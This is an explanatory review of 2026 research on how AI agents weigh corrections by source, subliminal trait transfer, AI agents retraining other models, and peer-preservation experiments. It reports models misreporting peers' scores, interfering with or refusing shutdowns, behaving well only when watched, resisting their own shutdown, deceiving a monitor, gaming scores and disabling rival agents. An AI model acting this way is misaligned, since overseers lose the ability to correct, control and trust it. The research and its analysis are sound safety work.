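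In a second experiment, a more forceful user had a larger effect on some models. The models had no search tool but received passages that contained the right answer. When a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 40.3%. When the model's own earlier turn stated the wrong answer confidently, it fell to 57.2%. Qwen3.5 and Gemma lost at most 3.5 points in either condition. With the insistent user, gpt-oss lost 12.6 points, but it declined to answer more often than it agreed. Because the speaker, the wording and the request all differed between the two conditions, the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from the speaker being the user.

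Clear evidence mattered more than the source of the correction. Five models gave 180 answers to nine questions that a reviewed excerpt settled. Half of the answers came after a wrong guess, and none of those repeated it.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tests other sender labels. A model receives a wrong draft answer to a question it can answer correctly on its own, and only the stated source of the draft changes. The table shows the share of correct answers that the model abandoned.

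| Model | No draft | From "a teammate" | From "an unverified tool" | No source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 26.6% | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 8.6% |

Each figure is based on 64 or 70 questions, and the differences between labels amount to three questions at most. Even the word "unverified" had little effect, and so did a note that the evidence takes precedence over the draft. The choice of target agent mattered far more than the label. When the draft came from a teammate, GPT-4o mini abandoned its answer about six times as often as Kimi did.

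### Messages labelled "human" or "AI"

At least four studies published in 2026 compare the same content from a source described as human and from one described as AI. They label answers, predictions or written comments, but none labels an instruction, a veto or an order to stop. An agent may respond differently to an order to abandon its assigned task than to an opinion on a quiz question, so the results below are only indirect evidence about overseers.

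Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people go along with a group's obviously wrong answer. They tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on nine sets of questions, showing each model seven other participants who agreed on a wrong answer. Models gave up their own answer for the group's 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabeled, 17.4% when they were labeled as AI assistants, and 11.8% when they were labeled as humans. Only the increase for AI assistants was statistically significant.

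These effects are small compared with others in the same study. Dividing participants into a meaningless "Group Blue" and "Group Green" cut the rate to 4.2% when the wrong answers came from the other group. Describing the participants as "safety-aligned" raised it to 19.6%, and describing them as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. Telling an agent that its reviewer is safety-certified may therefore influence the agent more than telling it whether the reviewer is a person.

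Soffer and colleagues also let the models reason in writing before answering. The unlabelled rate halved to 6.7%, and the AI and human labels no longer had a significant effect. Since coding agents commonly reason before they act, the labels may matter less for them than the main results suggest.

An overseer is often the only one who objects. Soffer and colleagues tested something close to this by adding one participant who gave the right answer. In people, one such ally greatly reduces conformity. In the models, an ally from the same group as the wrong majority made no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, an ally from the other group raised the rate at which models followed the majority from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over the three kinds of grouping. When the majority came from the other group, an ally from the model's own group lowered the rate from 7.6% to 5.2%.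 The rise was smallest when the groups were AI and human, and reasoning removed it. Pressure to conform also occurs outside quizzes. Investigators of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face found it among the agents involved.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found a much larger effect, but it came from expertise. They gave four models yes-or-no questions along with a sentence reporting that friends, domain experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. When nine sources agreed on a wrong answer to a reading comprehension question, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time if the sources were experts and 16.0% if they were other models. On moral questions the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%, though the models often got those wrong even without the added sentence. Friends had about the same influence as other language models.

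In a second test, one human and one model disagreed. Between 81% and 95% of the models' changes of answer went towards the human when the human was an expert, but only 28% to 40% did when the human was a friend. Bajaj and Tiganj did not test an AI described as an expert, so their results can't show whether human expertise has more influence than the same expertise credited to a machine.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, had eight models rate how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. On average, every model rated the human higher, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. They then showed the models ten past predictions from each source and had them bet $100 on one. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, but the models bet on the algorithm up to 70% of the time, depending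 on the task. These models date from mid-2024, so the size of the bias may have changed. The gap between the models' stated trust and their bets is still a reason to doubt an agent's own account of whose corrections it would accept.

People seem to be more sensitive to these labels than models are. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people comments that contained logical fallacies and varied the labels for who had written them. People were more likely to be misled by a fallacy labelled as written by a human, with or without AI help. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same comments more consistently across labels. However, greater trust doesn't always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but final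 donations did not differ between people with an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser.

### Authority and permission

An AI overseer could gain influence from an official-sounding title if models defer more to authority than to humans. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) compared two ways of presenting the same wrong answer to a trivia question. Either a note attributed the answer to "the verified source", or the user claimed to be a domain expert and to be pretty sure of it. The note made seven of eight models abandon between 45% and 88% of the answers they had got right without it. The user's claim had a smaller effect on most models. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was not swayed by either.

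They then looked for the cause inside the models. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kumar and Chopra compared the activations with and without each kind of endorsement and found one pattern for the verified source and another for the user. They subtracted each pattern while the model was working and measured how its answers changed. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with the source when it was wrong by 70 percentage points, and agreement with the user when the user was wrong by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42.

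The separation was less clean in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the user by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user pattern did. The two patterns overlap heavily, and Kumar and Chopra suggest that the models represent an endorsement in much the same way whoever gives it, with a small part that depends on the speaker. In a second test, they kept the prompt the same and shifted only the part of the activations that distinguishes a source from a user. This removed 55% to 61% of the difference between the two kinds of influence.

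Developers train models to avoid sycophancy, which is agreeing with users just to please them. These results suggest that such training may leave a model just as ready to accept a wrong statement from something that presents itself as a verified source. A model could therefore defer to a reviewer model that sends its verdict as a tool result, whether or not the verdict is right. However, the experiments used single questions, and Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the influence carries over to what an agent does next.

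An agent also has to decide what to do when two authorities disagree. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state environmental regulation called for buying toner cartridges from certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the rule, the fine for breaking it, and what other people in the company said.

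A note that a manager had given the assistant freedom to choose any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy of putting cost first had a more consistent effect, leaving five of the models at 4% or below. Neither a manager nor a board can waive a state regulation, but the agents mostly acted as if they could. Employees who merely asserted authority reduced compliance less. When an employee acknowledged the rule and announced that they were overriding it, gpt-oss still complied 67% of the time. When the employee gave an urgent deadline instead, it complied 9% of the time, and none of the twelve models complied more often than that. With only 25 runs per combination, the individual percentages are rough, but a drop this consistent is unlikely to be chance.

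These agents seem to respond more to a plausible reason than to a claim of rank. A neutral question also worked well. When an employee asked the assistant to double-check its choice, most assistants that had picked a certified supplier kept it, and those that had broken the rule often corrected themselves. A similar message from the critic in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments worked less well. One likely reason is that these agents could check their choice against the rule in their instructions, whereas an agent unsure of a trivia answer had nothing to check it against. The exception was GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, which tended to abandon good choices when challenged and keep bad ones.

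### Checking who sent the message

These labels are only text, so anyone who can write to an agent can fake them. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. Obeying every stop order makes an agent easy to sabotage, but an agent that is suspicious of such orders may ignore its real operator.

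This ambiguity also makes shutdown experiments hard to interpret, because an agent that keeps working after being told to stop may be resisting shutdown or may have taken the message for an attack. *ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses this by inserting a shutdown request into recorded agent runs and letting the agent check the request's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Agents that didn't stop still sometimes cited doubts about the request's authority, along with the importance of finishing the task. A valid signature shows that the request came from a holder of the key, which could be a human operator or a reviewer model, but it doesn't show whether the order is a good one.

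### One lying peer among four

A genuine overseer may still be wrong or compromised. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested whether agents notice when one of their sources is unreliable. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, without seeing the conditions itself. Four scripted "scouts" each reported on part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision, and the agent was not warned that any scout might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, the liar would eventually contradict the honest scouts.

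Anthropic compared each model with a simple policy that believes every report and with one that stops using the liar once the contradictions expose it. In the routing test, accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, stayed at about 85%, while the company's Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the better policy.

In off-switch terms, the agent is estimating its overseer's reliability from the overseer's record. The weaker models do this badly, so a faulty AI overseer could steer them for some time before they discounted its messages. The routing test is also easier than real oversight in that the agent could compare the liar with three honest scouts. Many deployed agents have only one reviewer, whose messages may not contradict anything else the agent reads. Anthropic did not test human scouts or scouts described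 as human, so the experiment can't show whether agents would be quicker to doubt a person.

Making agents more suspicious would cause a different problem. In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. Every agent knew some facts that favoured the worse option, and individual agents held other facts that should have decided the choice in favour of the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right. An overseer who has seen something the others have not is in the same position as the agent with the decisive fact. Anthropic points out that a general increase in trust or suspicion would fix one of these failures while worsening the other, and that human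 institutions avoid this by making trust depend on things like reputation.

### Feedback from people and from models

A message corrects an agent for one session, whereas further training changes how it behaves from then on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, people read pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the target model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In the AI-feedback version, a language model picks the better answer, usually by following written principles.

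Constitutional AI, a well-known form of AI feedback that Anthropic introduced in 2022, used human judgements to train for helpfulness and AI judgements to train for harmlessness. In 2023, researchers at Google trained one model to write summaries using human feedback and another using AI feedback. Compared with summaries from a model trained with neither, people preferred the AI-feedback model's 71% of the time and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. This was an important early sign that AI raters could replace people on a routine task. But the models and AI raters were far weaker than today's, and similar average scores don't show that models learn the same things from both kinds of feedback.

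More recent work suggests that people still contribute something models can't supply themselves. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) finds that models consistently improve when they have the corrections users give during a conversation. This matches Tong's distinction between knowing what an action will do and knowing what the person wants. For example, a model can check whether code runs, but a user who asked for something else has to say so.

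### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When one AI supplies training data for another, it may pass on traits that nobody intended. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can happen even when the data has no visible connection with the trait, and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model to love cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers. They trained a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats far more often than before training.

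The leading explanation depends on the two models starting with the same weights, the billions of values that determine a model's behaviour. Each weight affects many things at once. The cat instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to choose. Training a copy of the same model to choose those numbers shifts its weights in a way that also makes "cat" more likely. In a model with different weights, the same number choices may have nothing to do with cats.

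*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that the model a student is built on strongly affects how much of its teacher's trait it picks up. Two student models were trained on the same million number lists, all written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the student built on Llama, a different company's model, did so in a few percent. The Llama student had named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training, so a little of the trait did transfer.

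Other tests found no transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a liking for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters in words answered general instructions, and a Qwen student trained on those answers became better at counting letters. A student built on Nemotron, from a different family, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for one trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers.

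However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' starting weights, training text, size and design one at a time, and concluded that subliminal learning doesn't require teacher and student to share any of them. It also cites work in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text filtered to remove any mention of those preferences. So a shared base model makes subliminal learning much stronger but isn't necessary, particularly when the data is written language.

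Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small set of adjustments to add to them. The effect was strongest for adjustments of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A small change in context could also remove most of it. One Qwen student, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the conversation began with the same standard introduction as in training. Without that introduction, it named them in 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues therefore regard subliminal learning as an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. But they could not examine how OpenAI trains its models through its commercial service, where Cloud and colleagues had found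 the effect reliably.

When one AI corrects another by training it, the risk of passing on an undetected fault is greatest if both come from the same base model, as they often will inside one company. Even a person who read every training example might not notice it happening. A company could reduce the risk by using a corrector from a different model family, but the results for ordinary text suggest that this would not eliminate it.

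The main explanation for subliminal learning does not apply to data written by people, because a person does not share weights with the model. But human raters can also pass on traits by accident. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that models defer to experts partly because training on human preferences rewards cooperative behaviour, including deference to whatever the context presents. If so, raters who meant only to choose the more helpful answer also taught the models to agree. Unlike subliminal learning, this pattern could be found by looking through the ratings, since the preferred answers would visibly agree more. Whether people also pass on traits invisibly is an open question, which researchers could test by training a model on number lists written by people with a strong preference.

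### AI agents that retrain other models

AI systems can also work out how to correct other models, which used to be a job for researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten faults in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy, hallucination, social bias and obeying instructions hidden in documents.

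For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests. The score was the average share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed, calculated so that a method got no credit if it failed to improve even one test. Agents could see each other's results and build on them. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

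The agents' scores rose on all ten faults. For each fault, their top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and mostly persisted when another AI questioned the models over several turns. But the faults were far from fixed. In two of the sycophancy runs, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

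To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the faults and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human one. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human method. On the four faults where a human idea improved the model without damaging its other abilities, they took 8.6 hours.

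The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted one proposal and could not test or revise it, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and kept the best. Picking the highest of 150 slightly noisy scores also overstates the best method's performance. A fairer reading is that an agent that can run many experiments outperforms a person who can run none. The agents also had help from published human research. In a single test on sycophancy, removing their literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

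Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which they didn't, and the results were about the same. On this kind of problem, once the agents had the literature, it mattered little whether the first idea came from a person or a model. Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers judge research proposals better than models do, but the tasks differ. Good judgement is more valuable when experiments are expensive, and Chen and colleagues' agents could run a 30-minute test instead of relying on judgement.

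The experiment also had safeguards that matter for any AI correcting another. The agents could not train the target on answers from Claude or any larger model, and most methods used the target's own outputs. This rule was meant to ensure that gains came from the method, but it should also largely prevent Claude from passing its own traits to the target through subliminal learning. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, had to approve each method's code before it ran.

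A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by luck. Ten had written training data that imitated the tests, and eight had tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 also gave the final verdict on each suspicious case. An overseer that shares its target's faults may miss them, so 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

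In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used around 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. The corrected model scored 65% on an automated audit covering all ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The developers of Llama 2-Chat, a model from 2023, used over 1.4 million human comparisons. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Llama 2-Chat's training aimed at good behaviour in general and Sonnet 5 aimed only at the ten faults.

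These results depend on having a test that measures the fault. People chose the ten faults, and benchmarks for them already existed. Chen and colleagues note that agents would have nothing to work towards if a fault were new or rare, and that they did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Some faults may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, and testing for those would take far longer than 30 minutes per attempt.

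## Experiments on whether an AI will shut down another AI

In the experiments described so far, overseers judged actions, sent messages or supplied training data, but none had to shut down another model. Several groups have tested this since the spring of 2026, and most of the models failed to shut down the other AI at least some of the time. The failure rate depended on the model, what it had learned about the other AI, and how the test presented the shutdown.

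### Office work that would end another model's operation

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, reports the test that made peer-preservation widely known. The researchers placed a model in a fictional company called OpenBrain and gave it ordinary work that involved another AI agent, its *peer*. In one task, the model wrote a report for the peer on a year of financial data and gave a grade from A to C under company guidelines. The data showed steady losses, so the guidelines required a C, which would lead the company to shut the peer down. In another, the model marked 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark. The company would retire the peer if it scored below the pass mark, and the researchers chose answers that would fail. In two other tasks, the model managed files on a server that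 the company was about to switch off, and following the instructions meant losing the peer's weights.

Nobody told the model to protect the peer. The model learned about their shared history in one of three ways: from a company file it came across while working, from that file plus a mention in its instructions, or from a stored memory of earlier work. Potter and colleagues also varied the history, giving a cooperative peer a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a middling one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1.

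Accounts of the study differ on the number of models. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), an April report in Fortune, lists seven: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The later version of the study for ICML, a machine-learning conference, adds Claude Opus 4.5 as an eighth. Gemini 3.1 Pro was used only in a side test.

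All eight models protected the peer at least some of the time. Potter and colleagues sorted the failures into four kinds: misreporting the peer's results, interfering with the shutdown process, doing the job properly only when people seemed to be watching, and handling the peer's files against instructions. When Gemini 3 Flash had a good history with the peer, it interfered with the shutdown process in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro mishandled the peer's files in up to 97% of trials. These are the highest rates for particular models on particular tasks, so they are a poor guide to how a typical model behaves on a typical task.

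The models protected peers that had been cooperative much more than peers that had been uncooperative, but all of them still protected uncooperative peers to some degree. In the side test, Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently broke the file instructions when run in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two harnesses that companies use to run real agents. This makes it less likely that the researchers' own software caused the behaviour, although the company and the files were still invented.

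Having a peer also made models more likely to resist their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 31% of runs on average when it knew of a peer and in 1% when it did not. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a similar jump in a separate experiment with four models, in which GPT-4o went from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash from 2% to 83%. A company that tests each agent alone could therefore underestimate how likely the agent is to resist shutdown in a team.

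### Open refusal and covert non-compliance

When Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to complete a task that led to a peer's shutdown, it usually refused openly, telling the user that the shutdown was "unethical" and "harmful". It argued that the peer deserved an appeals process, and sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the shutdown. The other models in Kahn's report tended to act covertly, handing in work that looked finished but left the peer running.

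An AI overseer that refuses to shut down a peer, or covertly avoids doing so, has failed at its job. After an open refusal, the person in charge knows that the peer is still running and can shut it down without the model's help, whereas after a covert failure the person has a report that the peer passed and no reason to look further. A refusal is therefore more like a delay, provided that someone reads it and isn't persuaded by the model's argument for refusing. The experiments did not test how many people would be persuaded.

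Researchers usually record refusals separately from the four kinds of misbehaviour, so a model with low published rates for those four may still leave many shutdowns undone. Yang found that some models overrode the shutdown decision, some refused on moral grounds, and some complied fully. The models that complied fully show that an AI overseer need not override or refuse a shutdown decision.

Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that she did not know why Haiku refused openly. Kahn suggests that Anthropic's constitution for Claude may have influenced Haiku. In this document of principles, which the company uses in training, Anthropic says it will try to preserve the weights of retired models. The constitution does not tell Claude to protect other AIs, though, and it cannot explain why models from five other developers acted as they did.

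Potter and colleagues list several possible causes of the behaviour in general. The models may be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training text or applying too broadly what they learned about avoiding harm. The researchers also do not rule out that models have a real motive to preserve other models. Companies would need different remedies for these causes. For example, better-targeted safety training might correct an overly broad idea of harm, and making the scene less like a story might stop a model that is playing a role.

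The models' written reasoning gives some evidence that they did not fail because of a misunderstanding. Potter and colleagues gave the models a scratch pad and told them that nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash used it to weigh accurate scores against protecting its partner. A later replication used a small language model to classify Kimi K2.5's reasoning in runs where it had misbehaved. In 99% of those runs, Kimi K2.5 was classified as having noted that its action conflicted with its instructions and given a justification for going ahead. That figure is approximate because the small model may have misclassified some runs.

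### A replication, with a human colleague in the peer's place

*Peer preservation in LLMs* reran the tests on five of the eight models. In most scenarios, models again protected peers more when the history was better. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7% figure, differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues then reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged software, their results also differed from their published ones, so the original rate no longer describes the model that customers use. Google may have changed the model behind its commercial service in the meantime.

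To account for models that give everyone generous marks in the grading tasks, the replication's scoring also counts only the misreporting above a baseline. For good behavior that appears only under observation, it counts the difference between the watched and unwatched conditions.

In the replication's most informative variation, a low score would lead to a human employee losing their job instead of an AI being shut down, while the history of trust stayed the same. The four models tested protected the human and the AI about equally. A separate check confirmed that the models had understood the change, since their reports described the subject as a person in at least 99.8% of the human cases.

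If models protect people and AIs alike, a general reluctance to cause a colleague's loss explains the behavior better than loyalty among AIs does. However, the test was small. The write-up gives the number of runs per condition as 50 in one place and 100 in another. With either number, the test could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points between human and AI peers when the rates were near 50%.

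How strongly a model will protect a peer is hard to predict from its other properties. Within the Qwen3.5 family, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, larger models generally protected peers less, though not at every step up in size. Letting a model reason for longer increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and had no consistent effect in Kimi K3. An operator therefore cannot assume that a larger model or longer reasoning will prevent this behavior.

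The replication also tested one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three stages of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The four misbehaviour rates added up to 16.3% after the first stage, 17.5% after the second and 15.1% after the third. The mix changed more than the total, with mishandling of the peer's files falling from 9.1% to 2.8% and behaving well only when watched rising from 0.7% to 5.0%. If larger models followed the same pattern, a test that measured only file violations would show a large improvement even though the overseer was almost as unreliable as before.

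### Agents with no task to protect

Many earlier shutdown tests gave the model a job to finish, so it may have resisted shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from finishing. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026), by Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff, removes this explanation. According to the German trade publication etailment, the researchers, from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, gave the agents no assignment to complete before a shutdown and told them only to examine their environment.

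Across 17 models, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, according to Financial Express, an Indian newspaper. The rate in control runs was 8.4%, so the multi-agent setting accounts for roughly 30 of the 38 percentage points.

Knecht and colleagues then changed the scene and found that the rate moved a great deal.

| Change to the scene | Effect on interference | A comparable situation in real use |
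|---|---|---|
| More agents | Rose | A large team working on one project |
| A shutdown that is harder to reverse | Rose | Deleting a model's weights, as opposed to ending a session |
| An unfamiliar target | Fell | A reviewer that has never worked with the agent it reviews |
| An explicit ban on interfering | Fell, but not to zero | A rule in the agent's instructions |
| Shutdown presented as routine | Fell considerably across the models | Sessions that end every day on a schedule |
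| A task unrelated to the shutdown | Fell almost to zero | An agent busy with its own work |
| A task that itself triggers the shutdown | Rose again | An AI overseer told to stop another agent |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, since the study did not observe deployed systems. The last two rows matter most for anyone who wants to put an AI in charge of shutting down another. An agent with other work to do almost always left the shutdown alone, which is reassuring about bystanders. But an overseer's job is to stop the other agent, and the rates rose in the condition closest to that job.

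Most interventions in commercial products have the features that lowered the rate. When Claude Code ends a session after too many refusals, no weights are deleted, the event is routine, and the classifier that issued the refusals only judged whether each action was allowed. A setup in which an agent grades its teammates and knows that a low grade leads to permanent removal is much worse, because the agent is familiar with the target and the shutdown is final.

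Even a moderate rate of interference would limit the benefit of better detection. Suppose a reviewer agent recognises 90% of the agents that should be stopped and carries out the shutdown in 62% of those cases, the share of runs without interference in the study. It would stop about 56 of every 100 agents that it should, and perfect detection would raise that only to 62. These numbers are illustrative because the 62% comes from agents that were mostly not acting as overseers.

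The rise with the number of agents fits Agrawal and colleagues' conclusion that agents willing to defer individually can fail to defer as a group. The causes may differ, since familiarity with the target mattered in Knecht and colleagues' study but is not a factor in Agrawal and colleagues' game.

### Agents that disabled one another unasked

Overseers can also fail by stopping an agent that they should have left alone. In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model contradictory orders. Each copy had its own machine and was told to rewrite a program on a shared fourth machine, but each was given a different target programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model.

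All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Without being asked to, they began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own, and in many runs one agent disabled its rivals. Their administrator rights on the shared machine made this possible, and each had an order it could not carry out while the others kept working.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and in a *truce* if all three agreed on a way out, such as standing down. The fourth group was runs that never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

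The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look somewhat better than it was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at cooperating and can take forceful action faster. The order of events matters to an overseer because an agent that disables another for an hour and then apologises may already have interrupted urgent work.

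Some truces were also not what the users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest between the three versions of the program and accept the result. In one, the agent working in the language Rust thought about how to choose measures that looked neutral but would favour Rust. It won, and the losers dropped their own users' orders. In the better truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained that their orders conflicted and asked a person to decide.

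These results seem to be the opposite of peer-preservation, in which models made an effort to keep another AI running. Here, copies of a single model disabled each other. The difference may come from what the scenarios emphasised. Potter and colleagues gave models a record of a working relationship and no reason to see the peer as an obstacle. Anthropic's agents had no shared history, and each could succeed only if the others failed. Knecht and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar targets is consistent with this explanation. Apparently no experiment has varied both the relationship and the conflict, which would show which has more influence.

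A second example of the same fault is much weaker evidence. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a 16-day simulation by the startup Emergence, in which agents built on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models ran seven identical simulated worlds. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another bot. The report gives no rate or comparison group, so it shows only that this can happen. This weakness is plausible, though, because Anthropic's tests with lying scouts found that weaker models were slow to discount an unreliable source. An AI overseer that believes a false accusation could shut down an agent that has done nothing wrong.

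### How far the staged tests carry

Critics object that these scenarios are invented and that their details may produce the behaviour. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) develops this argument for the related case of models that resist their own shutdown. He accepts that some current systems do so in some situations, but argues that the evidence does not show they would do so when a catastrophe was at stake. He gives four reasons. The leading experiment involved no serious harm. It was a single study of a single task. Grok 4, one of thirteen models, accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions. And the resistance disappeared when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to comply with the shutdown, or why it was happening.

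His point about harm largely applies to the peer tests too. In most of Potter and colleagues' tasks, the peer's only fault was poor performance, and keeping a mediocre agent running does little harm. One set of the peer's answers did count as harmful, but under an invented standard that forbade content related to the colour red. A model that spares a poorly performing peer might still stop one that is deleting a customer's database, but nobody seems to have tested this.

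The objection to relying on a single study is weaker here, because Potter and colleagues, the replication, Yang, and Knecht and colleagues all found the behaviour using different scenarios and partly different models. All eight models in the original study showed it, so it doesn't come from one unusual model. But some of these studies share a design, and an error in that design would carry over to the replication.

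In Knecht and colleagues' study, instructions banning interference reduced it but did not eliminate it, whereas Google DeepMind's clarifications eliminated resistance in the tests that Thorstad discusses. The clarifications gave the models a procedure or a reason, not just a prohibition. An operator who wants one AI to shut down another should probably give it a procedure or a reason too. Presenting the shutdown as routine also seems to help.

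The wording of a test can accidentally produce its result. Kahn reports that in March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that models' blackmail and other efforts to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. The behaviour nearly vanished without that language, which companies almost never use. This explanation does not easily extend to tests of whether a model will shut down another AI. Song says that her team's prompts contained no such language, and Knecht and colleagues gave the agents no goal that a shutdown would threaten.

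It is harder to dismiss the possibility that cues about loyalty influenced the models. Companies don't normally keep files scoring how much two AI agents trust each other, so a model trained on a lot of fiction might well take such a file as a sign that it is in a story about loyalty. The models protected peers most when the file described a warm relationship, which is consistent with this explanation but also with the models responding to the relationship itself. The tests so far can't separate the two. Models also protected peers with a trust score of only 2.1, which a story about loyalty explains less well.

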